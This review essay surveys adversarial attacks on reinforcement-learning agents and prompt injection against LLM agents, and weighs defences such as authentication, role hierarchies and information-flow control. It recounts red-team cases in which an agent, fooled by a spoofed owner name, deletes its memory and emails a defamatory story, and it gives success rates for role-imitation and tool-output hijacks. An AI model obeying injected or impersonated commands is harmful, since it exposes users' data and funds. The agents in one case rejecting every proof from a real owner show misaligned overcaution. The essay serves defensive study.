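*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrected an error in $\alpha$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice, the correction changes $\alpha$ by only about 1%. But at that discount factor, $\alpha$ is so large that the bound is informative only if the attacker can shift the action probabilities by less than one percentage point. The bound is better treated as a reason for the training method than as a guarantee about the trained agent.

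For each state the agent visits, the method estimates how far the worst observation within the budget could change the agent's action, and adds a penalty for that change to the training objective. In the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, attackers who changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range cut an ordinary agent's score from 21 to −21, but an agent trained with the penalty still scored 21. With a simulated humanoid robot, the strongest attack cut an ordinary agent's score from 5,271 to 884, but a penalised agent's only from 6,624 to 6,074.

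A more obvious approach is to attack the agent while it learns. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes an early version that periodically adds altered states to the stored experience the agent learns from. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a simulated hopping robot in half of its training steps, it barely learned to hop. It scored 174 even when tested without an attack, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the effects of false observations build up over an episode, so attacks that are too strong can make the task unsolvable, while the agent learns little from weak ones.

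### Training against a learned attacker

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a better attacker to train against. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary decision process. Its state is the true state, its action is the false observation, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Reinforcement learning can therefore train the attacker, which needs to run the agent but doesn't need access to its internals. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, the strongest earlier attack cut the robot's score from 5,687 to 268. The learned attacker cut it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards.

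Planning ahead helps an attacker because a wrong action isn't always harmful. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives a grid example in which the best and worst routes share a step, so an attacker who disrupts the best action everywhere also keeps the agent off the worst route. The paper's attacker first learns a policy that gets as little reward as possible, then chooses false observations that lead the victim to imitate it.

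The 2021 defence, alternating training with learned adversaries, repeatedly trains the attacker against the current agent, then the agent against the current attacker. It also gives the agent a memory, because when the attacker is fixed, the agent faces the partially observable kind of problem described earlier, in which past observations help. In a small grid world, an attacker that could report the agent's position as a neighbouring square kept sending a memoryless agent into a trap, even though the agent's policy was perfect without an attacker. A policy that used past observations reached the goal almost as well as if there were no attacker.

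The table gives average scores for four simulated robots without an attack, and then under the most damaging of six types of attack:

| Robot | Ordinary training | Penalty | Learned attacker, memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
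| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

The penalty accounts for much of the performance in the last column. Without it, the Ant agent with a memory and a learned attacker scored only 716 under attack.

These scores also depend on how thoroughly researchers tested each method. Andam and colleagues tested each one against 2,328 attackers per robot, where earlier studies used 30 to about 200. Their Walker2d agent trained with the 2020 penalty fell from 6,129 to 401 under attack, although its scores varied greatly between episodes. Because they trained new agents, this doesn't show that the original ones were equally weak, but it does show that the penalty alone is unreliable. Their own method adjusts the penalty's weight during training, raising it whenever the estimated loss under attack exceeds a set tolerance. This raised Walker2d's score under attack to 3,866 but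 gave no improvement on Hopper, where the best of the eight methods they compared reached only 1,487.

### Acting for the worst of the possible states

All these agents choose an action as if the observation were true, or at best let a neural network find its own use for past observations. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, instead had the agent keep an explicit set $M$ of states it might really be in. After each action $a_t$, the agent works out every state it could have reached, and then keeps only those close enough to the new observation $\tilde s_{t+1}$:

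$$M_{t+1} = \{s' : p(s' \mid s, a_t) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in M_t\} \,\cap\, B(\tilde s_{t+1})$$

It then chooses the action with the best worst case, $\arg\max_a \min_{m \in M} Q(m, a)$, where $Q(m,a)$ is the total reward it expects from action $a$ if the true state is $m$. Tan and colleagues' controller treats its plausible states in much the same way.

Suppose a robot in a corridor of numbered squares knows that an attacker can shift its position reading by at most one. It reads 5, so it must be on square 4, 5 or 6. It moves one square to the right, which would put it on 5, 6 or 7, and reads 5 again, which rules out 7. It moves right again, to 6 or 7, and reads 5 a third time. Only square 6 is within one square of that reading, so the robot knows where it is. However, if the attacker adds one to every reading, the robot can't narrow its position to fewer than three squares, at least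 until it reaches a wall.

Sun and Zheng approximated this set with a neural network in a continuous grid world with gold to find and a bomb to avoid. Under a strong attack with a large budget, their agent scored 177, compared with −36 for an ordinary agent and −68 for one trained with the penalty. Against another attack, their agent scored 176 when it both tracked the possible states and chose actions for the worst case, 46 when it only tracked the states, and −71 when it only chose for the worst case.

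For video games, Sun and Zheng found the possible states differently, because adding noise to the pixels almost always produces a picture that the game could never show. They trained a diffusion model, a network that turns noisy images into realistic ones, on frames from normal play, and used it to clean up each frame before the agent acted. With changes of up to 15/255 per pixel, their agent still scored 19.3 in Pong, while the penalised agent scored −20. Most of the improvement came from the diffusion model, since the agent scored 18.8 with it but without the worst-case rule. This kind of cleaning also helps when the noise is random. *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2025) reports at least 14% higher returns than other methods on simulated robot tasks with no attacker.

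In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) asked whether the 2024 method's robustness came from its training or from the worst-case rule it uses when acting. They trained agents 500 times on a five-by-five grid where each move reduces the reward by 1, gold adds 10, a bomb subtracts 10, and an episode stops after 1,000 moves. The attacker could report a neighbouring cell in place of the agent's true one. The researchers scored each agent by its worst result across tests with 21 learned attackers and with no attacker.

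| Training | Acts on the observation as if true | Acts for the worst possible state |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −969 | not tested |
| Under attack, with ordinary learning updates | −950 | −848 |
| Under attack, with worst-case learning updates | −976 | −744 |

Training under attack barely helped unless the agent also reasoned about which states it might be in when it acted. This suggests that, at least for this family of methods, even a well-trained policy cannot simply trust its observations.

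Even the best combination did badly here. Attackers who could see the agent's set of possible states cut its average score from −159 to −435. Without an attacker, it averaged −687, while an ordinary agent scored 7. Three or four cells usually remained possible, some of them near the bomb, so the agent dithered until time ran out in 70% of episodes. In more than half of the 500 runs, it scored worst when nobody was attacking it. However, a one-cell error is large on such a small map. On a continuous version with a smaller budget, the method scored only slightly below the ordinary agent without an attacker (3.7 against 4.1), and it scored 2.0 under an attack that reduced the ordinary agent's score to −20.8.

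### Attacks that change the scene

The diffusion defence succeeded partly because the attacks were easy to undo. Noise of 15/255 makes a street scene grainy but leaves the pedestrians visible. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2025), Sun, Liu and colleagues dropped the limit on pixel changes and used a diffusion model for the attack.

The attack uses a model that learns from normal play to generate the next frame from the recent history. It steers each generated frame towards one that will make the agent choose an action that is bad for the true state, while a second network keeps the frame realistic. The SHIFT-O version starts from the true history and changes part of the scene, for instance by removing a pedestrian from a crossing. SHIFT-I builds on the frames it has already forged, so the agent's car can appear to have passed the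 crossing while it is still approaching.

They tested both on agents playing video games and driving in the AirSim simulator. The last three columns give the scores under SHIFT-O and then SHIFT-I, with the attack active at every step. The history-based cleaner is another diffusion defence, which reconstructs the true frame from recent observations.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no attack | Trained with the penalty | Sun and Zheng's diffusion defence | History-based cleaner |
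|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 / −20.8 | −20.6 / −21.0 | −14.0 / −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 21.8 / 10.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −375 / −337 | −116 / −303 | −185 / −302 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 5.4 / 3.7 | 18.8 / 4.8 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, Sun and Zheng noticed that an agent that always moves forward, whatever is on the screen, scores about 21. Their defended agent did no better than that under SHIFT-O, and did worse under SHIFT-I.

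The forged frames were also more convincing than the noisy ones. A detector trained on normal frames gave the noisy frames anomaly scores about four to six times as high as those of the SHIFT frames. Yet against the diffusion defence in Freeway, SHIFT-I changed the agent's action in 51% of steps, while noise of 15/255 changed it in at most about 10%.

This attacker has a lot of help: access to a clean copy of the environment, the agent's policy and defences, and the true state at every moment. Sun and colleagues also point out that no existing attack manages to change the meaning of the scene, fit what the agent saw before, and stay close to the true sequence of events. A pedestrian who vanishes between two frames doesn't fit the history. SHIFT-I avoids such jumps, but its story drifts so far from reality that one true frame from another source could expose it. (Other attacks keep the whole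 sequence of observations statistically close to normal, though Sun and colleagues say that these don't scale to images.)

### What the budget leaves out

Venkatesh and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks like SHIFT, because their method needs a known limit on how far an observation can be from the truth. That limit is hard to set for forged messages. Changing one character of a web address can send the sales file to a stranger, while an honest service can reword its whole notice without changing the meaning. A forger may also write a notice from scratch instead of altering a true one.

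The alternative is to let the attacker substitute any message, so that $B(s)$ contains every state. Zhang and colleagues set that case aside because the problem can become trivial, as it would in the upload example. The penalty would train the agent to do the same thing whether the notice read "deprecated" or "in use", so it would avoid being misled by forged notices only by ignoring real ones too. Observations would no longer rule out any of the states in $M$, and the agent would have to rely on what it knew at the start and how the world can change. A diffusion model wouldn't help either, because a well-written forgery already looks like a normal notice.

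The framework also does not account for the probability that nobody is attacking. A worst-case rule treats a slightly suspicious inbox the same as one an attacker certainly controls, whereas the Bayesian calculation distinguished between them. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 analysis covers only attackers whose choices depend solely on the current state. This excludes replays, because a replayed message depends on what the agent received earlier.

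Training on hostile inputs can still be useful for text. For example, developers train language models to rank messages by the sender's role. This relies on attackers being able to write to only some parts of the input, but it doesn't require a limit on how much they can change in those parts.

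## Authenticating who sent an observation

An attacker can write anything in an email but usually can't choose the account number that the mail service attaches to it. A long-standing view in computer security is that trust should rest on attributes like this, which an attacker can't set, and not on a familiar name or an official tone. An agent that follows this view has to establish who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. It doesn't have to assume a limit on how many sources are compromised or how far an observation can be from the truth.

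Authentication could make the upload notice much stronger evidence. With a 10% chance that an attacker controlled the email account, the notice raised the agent's belief in "deprecated" to only 0.31. If the service signs its notices, and there is only a 0.1% chance that anyone else can produce its signature, a signed notice raises the belief to 0.81, almost as high as on a perfectly honest channel (0.83).

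### Which attributes a forger can set

| Attribute | Who sets it | What a forger needs |
|---|---|---|
| Display name | The account holder | A change of settings |
| Writing style | The writer | Some examples to imitate |
| Role claimed in the text, such as "administrator" | The writer | Nothing |
| Account number or user ID | The platform | Control of the account |
| Cryptographic signature | Anyone who can use the private key | The key, or control of the device that holds it |
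| Role tag | The scaffold | Control of the scaffold |

A *cryptographic signature* is a number computed from a message and a private key that only the sender holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message, and changing a single character makes the check fail. The *scaffold* is the software around a language model that runs its tools, stores its memory and assembles its input. A *role tag* is a marker that the scaffold adds to the model's input to show whether text comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself.

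### The owner's name in a new channel

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes an experiment from February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of language-model agents. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory, control of their own virtual machines, and access to Discord. One agent, Ash, ran on Kimi K2.5 and had an owner named Chris.

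In Case Study 8, a researcher who wasn't the owner kept asking Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Discord user IDs stay the same when a display name changes, so Ash noticed the mismatch and refused again.

Next, the researcher opened a new private channel with Ash, still using the name "Chris". Ash could not see the earlier conversation from there, or the suspicions it had recorded. It inferred from the display name and tone that this was its owner, and began carrying out privileged requests, such as shutting down the system, without checking further. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted the files holding its memory, tool settings, character definition and records of its dealings with people. The researcher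 also changed the agent's name and reassigned administrative access, which amounted to a complete takeover. Another researcher later used the same trick to tell Ash about an invented emergency that defamed someone, and Ash emailed the story to its whole mailing list.

The user ID was as hard to forge in the private channel as in the public one, but Ash had nothing to compare it with there. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID into the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent has it in every channel. They warn that this solves the problem only on Discord, and that an agent working across many platforms may have no stable identifier to rely on.

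The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The experiment also gave untrusted people direct access to the agents' chat channels, against the security advice for OpenClaw, the open-source framework the agents used.

In Case Study 12, a researcher sent an agent text that looked like system configuration, including tags that supposedly switched off its safety rules. The agent refused more than 14 variations and replied that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". However, the researcher was asking for things like instructions for hotwiring cars, which the agent might have refused to give anyone. Shapira and colleagues think it was responding to the content of the requests, so the case doesn't show that it could tell real authority from fake.

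### Ranking messages by role

A language model receives its messages as one long sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The scaffold uses special tokens to mark where each message starts and ends, and puts the role next to the opening one. If someone types the same characters into an email, the software converts them into ordinary tokens, so a writer can't produce the real marker. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model could therefore find the true role of any passage by looking back to the last special token and reading the role beside it. Even a two-layer network could do this.

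Developers train models to give the roles different authority. OpenAI's order, from most to least authority, is system, developer, user, tool. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines this order as a procedure that starts with the set $R$ of all possible responses and goes through the roles in turn. At each role, $C$ is the set of responses that satisfy that role's instructions. If $R$ and $C$ overlap, $R \cap C$ becomes the new $R$. Otherwise, $R$ stays the same and the model ignores the conflicting instructions.

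If the user wants an answer in English and a web page contains an instruction to answer only in French, no response can satisfy both, so the model ignores the page's instruction. Taken literally, though, the procedure allows a command on the page that conflicts with no other instruction, such as one to send a copy of the summary elsewhere, unless a higher role explicitly forbids it. The procedure also doesn't apply to the upload notice, which contains no instruction.

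To train a model to follow this order, Guo and colleagues gave it tasks with a simple rule from a higher role, such as never revealing a PIN. A second language model kept rewriting a message from a lower role until the message was likely to make the first model break the rule. A short program checked each response, and reinforcement learning rewarded the model for obeying the higher role. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, so the model couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

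After this training, OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini followed the higher role in 94.1% of cases on average across 16 tests, up from 84.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to its responses, the rate rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one attempt in eight still succeeded. In ordinary use, the share of conversations in which graders preferred it to an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

Role tags are also a crude guide to who wrote something. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises relying on a few role labels fixed during training. An email from the agent's employer and one from a stranger are both tagged as tool output, so the model has to tell them apart by the sender field inside the text.

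### Whether models follow the tags

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models use role tags to work out who is speaking. They took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five tags in turn (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool). They recorded the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally for each token, and trained a simple classifier, called a *role probe*, to predict the tag from them. Since the text was the same under all five tags, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag.

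For any new token, the probe gives the probability that the model represents it as belonging to each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability for the user role "Userness". They took text that real users had written in 200 conversations, put it inside tool tags, and applied the probes to it. In four models, Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability for the tool role never exceeded 20%. Userness would have dropped to nearly zero if the models had assigned roles according to the tags.

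The same thing happened with the model's own reasoning. In one conversation about gardening, reasoning text scored 85% for the reasoning role with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. These models treated text in the style of a role almost the same as text with that role's tag, and followed the style when the two conflicted.

An attacker can exploit this by imitating the style of a trusted role. When Ye and colleagues inserted text in the style of a model's reasoning, 61% of their attacks on chat models succeeded. Rewriting the same arguments without that style lowered the success rate to 10%.

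They also made 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent that was summarising web pages. Each page contained the same command to send out a private file, but the surrounding text presented the command's origin in different ways. The hijacking succeeded in 2% of attempts where the command's Userness was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The surrounding text could have affected obedience in other ways, but Userness still predicted success among attempts that claimed the same role. That makes role confusion the most likely explanation, at least for models of the size they probed (20 to 120 billion parameters).

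Edelman and colleagues later tested larger commercial models and found that style is only part of the problem. Models also rely on structure, meaning anything that resembles the start of a new message, and often fail to distinguish real special tokens from imitations. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely misled by style alone but failed on imitated structure, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was misled more often by style.

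Attacks that imitated both were very effective. In one test, the injected tasks came from the same pool of harmless tasks as the user's own, so a model couldn't resist merely by recognising a harmful request. The attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the figure was 72.5%. In another test, the researchers gave models malicious instructions either directly from the user or hidden in a tool's output:

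| Model | Followed when the user asked | Followed when hidden in tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

For four of the six models, it made little difference whether the instruction came from the user or an attacker. These tests let the attacker insert any characters, and a tool that filters out imitation markers would offer some protection.

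Edelman and colleagues think that models learn the wrong cues because style, structure and tag nearly always agree in ordinary training data. A model that relies on any of the three gets the role right, so training doesn't favor the one that can't be forged. Adding attacks to the training data helped only against the same type of attack. After they trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading style, imitations of its own markers still fooled it. Training against imitated markers gave no protection against misleading style.

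Models can still represent internally what counts as an instruction before they use that distinction to decide what to do. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, gave small models the same command either as a request to carry out or as part of a note to summarise. A classifier could tell the two apart from the hidden states, scoring about 0.92 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), even when quotation marks pointed to the wrong answer. Changing this internal signal in the first 16 layers of one model never changed which tool it chose, but the same change a few layers later redirected 82–98% of its choices.

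The scaffold always has a record of each message's true role, so it can compare that role with the one the model seems to assign it. Edelman and colleagues trained probes on conversations made of random tokens, and these separated clean tool outputs from successful attacks almost perfectly. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reports weaker results for an adaptation of Ye and colleagues' probes, which scored between 0.63 and 0.82 on the same scale. The comparison can catch only text that the model assigns to the wrong role, so it would miss a forged notice that the model correctly treats as an email.

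### Checking signatures outside the model

Ordinary software can check a signature exactly, so imitating a trusted source's style doesn't help a forger pass. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) applies this to an agent's memory. The scaffold signs every legitimate record when it stores it, and a separate program discards any record without a valid signature before the model sees it. This stopped forged memories, but a fake tool response could still convey forged authority because only memory records were signed. Every channel would need the same check.

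*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes a signed receipt for each tool call. When the language model calls a tool, the scaffold runs it and signs a record of the tool's name, the time, and short fingerprints of the input and output. The model has no access to the signing key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) uses separate keys for different kinds of source, and deliberately provides no way to sign untrusted tool text or the model's own prose.

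That last restriction matters because a receipt can make unreliable information look reliable. If the upload agent reads a forged notice with its email tool, the receipt correctly records that the tool returned this text, but it doesn't establish who wrote the notice.

A signed message also needs a date, because a replayed one still carries the real sender's valid signature. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) includes a timestamp in each signed tool request so that software can reject requests that are too old.

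Adoption of signing is still limited. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of technical measures for governing AI, Anthropic signs the reasoning blocks its Claude models produce, so its service can confirm that Claude wrote a block when a developer sends it back in a later request. There is still no agreed specification for tool-call signatures that outsiders could check. *AEX* (2026) proposes a specification for signing the outputs of hosted language models, and states that it doesn't prove an output is true.

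### Cameras that sign their pictures

An agent that examines photographs also needs to know who or what produced them. The main standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), defines *content credentials*, which are signed records attached to a file that describe its origin and any edits. *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) lists Google, OpenAI and TikTok among the standard's users.

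Google's Pixel phones sign photographs as the camera app takes them. To keep signing keys away from modified phones, Google uses *hardware attestation*, a signed report from the phone's hardware about the state of its software. The Pixel camera app holds the highest security rating that the C2PA currently awards.

In August 2026, the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated picture with a valid credential describing it as an unedited Pixel photograph. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) explains that the signing key never left the phone's secure hardware. Attestation covers only a few properties, such as whether the phone started up with the maker's own software, so a phone can pass while an attacker controls it. The attacker can then have the secure hardware sign any file. YouTube labelled one of Buchanan's fake videos as captured with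 a camera, though the label later disappeared.

Apple (2026) took a different approach in September with Reference Image, a mode on the iPhone 18 Pro models in which the camera sensor signs the picture. As Gregory describes it, each sensor generates its own key pair in the factory and never releases the private key. It signs the raw data and the earliest time the picture could have been taken, before any other part of the phone can change the data. A later timestamp sets the latest possible time. The user can then send the file to Apple's servers, which check it, make it viewable and add Apple's signature. That signature is the same for everyone, so it doesn't identify the photographer. If a sensor's pictures stop looking like what such a sensor should physically produce, Apple can revoke them all.

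This makes it harder to get a fabricated file signed, but someone can still photograph a fabricated picture on a screen. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection as soon as Apple published the design. The signature would be correct, because the light from the screen did reach the sensor. Apple also runs a private fraud check on the sensor data, but Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the check looks for pictures of screens.

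### Genuine satellite signals that arrive late

Satellite navigation has a similar weakness. Civilian signals are faint and their format is public, so an attacker can broadcast stronger imitations. In 2013, engineering students from the University of Texas demonstrated this aboard a yacht. They gradually overpowered the real GPS signals and steered the vessel off course.

Military navigation signals are encrypted, so no one without the key can imitate them. For civilian users, Europe's Galileo system has authenticated its open navigation messages since July 2025. Japan's QZSS has done so since 2024, and also broadcasts signatures for messages from GPS and Galileo. A receiver that supports these schemes can reject a message an attacker has made up.

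However, authenticating a navigation satellite's message does not show that it arrived without delay. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time it sent the signal, and the receiver works out its distance from the satellite using how long the signal took to arrive. An attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them unchanged, so they still pass authentication but arrive late. A delay of one microsecond adds about 300 metres to the apparent distance. If the attacker picks up all the signals with one antenna and rebroadcasts them with the same delay, the receiver treats the shared delay as an error in its own clock. It then calculates roughly the position of the attacker's receiving antenna instead of its own.

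Authentication therefore protects the content of a satellite's signal but not its arrival time, and the receiver needs both to calculate its position. To detect the delay, a receiver needs something the attacker doesn't control, such as its own accurate clock. A ship can also compare its satellite position with readings from its gyrocompass and motion sensors, which don't use radio signals. Authentication doesn't help against jamming, in which the attacker drowns out the signals.

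### Schneier and Raghavan's case for integrity

In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan (2025) argue that agents need this kind of protection throughout their design. They start from a model of fighter combat in which a pilot repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. A pilot could largely trust a radar return, because faking one meant overcoming physical limits. Faking a web page involves no such limits, and to be useful an agent has to read pages that anyone can write. An attacker can therefore supply the agent's observations instead of having to react faster than it does.

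Schneier and Raghavan conclude that integrity has to be part of the architecture and can't be added afterwards. Filters and rankings of authority work within the same stream of text as the attack, so an attacker can imitate the separators or claim a higher rank. Stored conversations make this worse by carrying the attack into later steps. They also argue that an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure, since checking every input takes time and skipping the checks is safe only for an agent with limited abilities.

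Their claim that no mechanism exists to mark the privileges of tokens seems too strong, as does Shapira and colleagues' similar description of prompt injection as a structural feature of language models. Special tokens do mark where each message begins, and text from outside can't contain them. Edelman and colleagues' results suggest that the problem is what models learn to do with these tokens. Other researchers have tried to make the roles harder to miss, for example by attaching the role to every token or by giving each role its own stream. Edelman and colleagues note that these studies report better resistance but didn't test imitated special tokens.

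Schneier and Raghavan's other objection is harder to answer. They ask, "How do you sign semantics?" A signature protects a string of characters, but an agent acts on what the characters mean. A service could sign an accurate notice about one product, and an agent could still apply it to another.

### When the authentic sender is the problem

Knowing who sent an observation is more useful when the sender controls the fact being reported. If the company that runs the upload service announces that it has retired an address, the announcement nearly settles whether the address is retired. A thermometer only measures the temperature, so its signed reading can still be wrong, just as a traitor in the Byzantine generals problem can sign a false message.

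An attacker may also have taken over the real sender's account. Case Study 15 of *Agents of Chaos* tested this possibility on two other agents, Doug and Mira. A researcher emailed them from a personal address, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and warning that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the message as a trick. To make sure, they messaged Andy's Discord account and got the reply that it was still Andy. An impostor would have given the same answer, so the reply should not have changed their beliefs. Shapira and colleagues add that the two agents then took each other's agreement as confirmation, although both were relying on that one account. The agents also turned down every other form of proof the researcher offered, so an owner who really had lost the accounts couldn't have convinced them.

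The chance of a takeover limits how much a signed notice should change the agent's beliefs. Suppose nobody can break the upload service's signature, but there is a 5% chance that an attacker can use its signing system or that an employee there is lying. A signed notice then raises the agent's belief in "deprecated" to 0.44 instead of 0.81. A longer key wouldn't help, but evidence from a separate channel would, as would limits on what a notice can make the agent do.

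Attackers can also sign their own messages. Someone who registers a web address that resembles the upload service's can send notices from it with valid signatures. Every check will pass, because the notices did come from that address. The agent will be safe only if it already knows the service's real address.

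## Letting observations inform an agent without commanding it

An attacker who takes over a supplier's email account can send forged invoices that pass every check on the sender. Some researchers therefore assume that an agent will sometimes believe a forgery, and they design the surrounding software to limit what the agent can do as a result. In these designs, a message may supply facts for a task but can't add tasks.

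One argument for defences outside the model is that training alone won't stop attacks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Better training can lower attackers' success rates. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a wider variety of attacks. Attackers who kept revising their text then succeeded in 0% to 10% of cases, depending on the model, though 10% is still a lot for an agent that can move money.

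### A plan written before reading the email

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a leading design of this kind, in 2025. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to use two language models, one that decides what to do but never reads untrusted text, and another that reads that text but has no tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL implements this.

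Suppose a user tells an agent, "Pay the invoice that Northgate emailed today." An attacker has tampered with the email, adding a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger and replacing the account number on the invoice with the attacker's own.

The first model, called the privileged model, sees only the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

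```
email   = find_email(sender="Northgate", date="today")
account = ask_reader("What is the account number?", email)
amount  = ask_reader("What is the amount due?", email)
send_money(recipient=account, amount=amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable that the privileged model can't see. To run the second and third lines, it passes the email to the other model, called the quarantined model, which returns an account number and an amount.

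The interpreter also labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy, which might forbid emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

The hidden command fails even if the quarantined model treats it as genuine, because that model can't forward anything and the program has no forwarding step. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property *control-flow integrity*, meaning that trusted information alone determines which tool calls are possible and in what order.

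The false account number, however, reaches the payment tool, because the quarantined model correctly copies it from the email and the interpreter passes it on. Unless a policy forbids this, the attacker gets the money.

A false fact can also change how much an agent pays. In an example from *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner, and an attacker inserts a false correction to the total. The agent then sends the colleague the wrong amount.

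### Tracking trusted and untrusted data

CaMeL's labels come from *information-flow control*, an approach from the 1970s that uses labels on data to restrict where a program may send it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) applies this approach to agents in a system called FIDES.

Each piece of data in FIDES has two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything computed from both kinds of data counts as untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

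Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data determined both the decision to act and the details of the action. It may send information only to people who are allowed to read it.

An ordinary agent can do very little under the first policy, because once it has read one untrusted email, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted data in variables, much as CaMeL does. Unlike CaMeL, it chooses its steps one at a time instead of writing the whole plan in advance, so it can react to trusted results.

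FIDES can also let a little untrusted information through. For example, a user may want the agent to create a calendar event only if an email requests a meeting. The quarantined model reads the email and may answer only "true" or "false". A single bit can't hold a hidden command, so a policy can allow the agent to act on the answer. But a forged notice could still make the answer wrong, for instance when the agent asks whether the upload address has been retired.

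### What the designers say about false facts

The FIDES settings that Costa and colleagues tested would not block a payment to the false account number. Their policy for sending money requires the decision to pay to be trusted, which it is because the user asked for the payment, but ignores the labels on the recipient and the amount.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can make the quarantined model return wrong results, for instance by telling it to write an empty summary. They suggest requiring trusted details where a wrong result would matter. But that policy would also block payment of every honest invoice whose account number came from an email.

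In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran into the same limit with Randori, an agent written in a small programming language that tracks labels. They verified the language's security guarantees with a proof checker. Randori can *endorse* an untrusted value, which means accepting it for use in a sensitive action, but it has to write the endorsement into its plan before it reads any outside data.

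Only two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded in simulated banking tasks. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill using the instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. Garby and colleagues call this attack "semantic in nature and out of scope for IFC-based defences" (IFC is information-flow control). Without endorsements, the labels blocked the attack, but Randori completed fewer ordinary tasks (30 of 48 instead of 36 with one model, and 26 instead of 31 with another).

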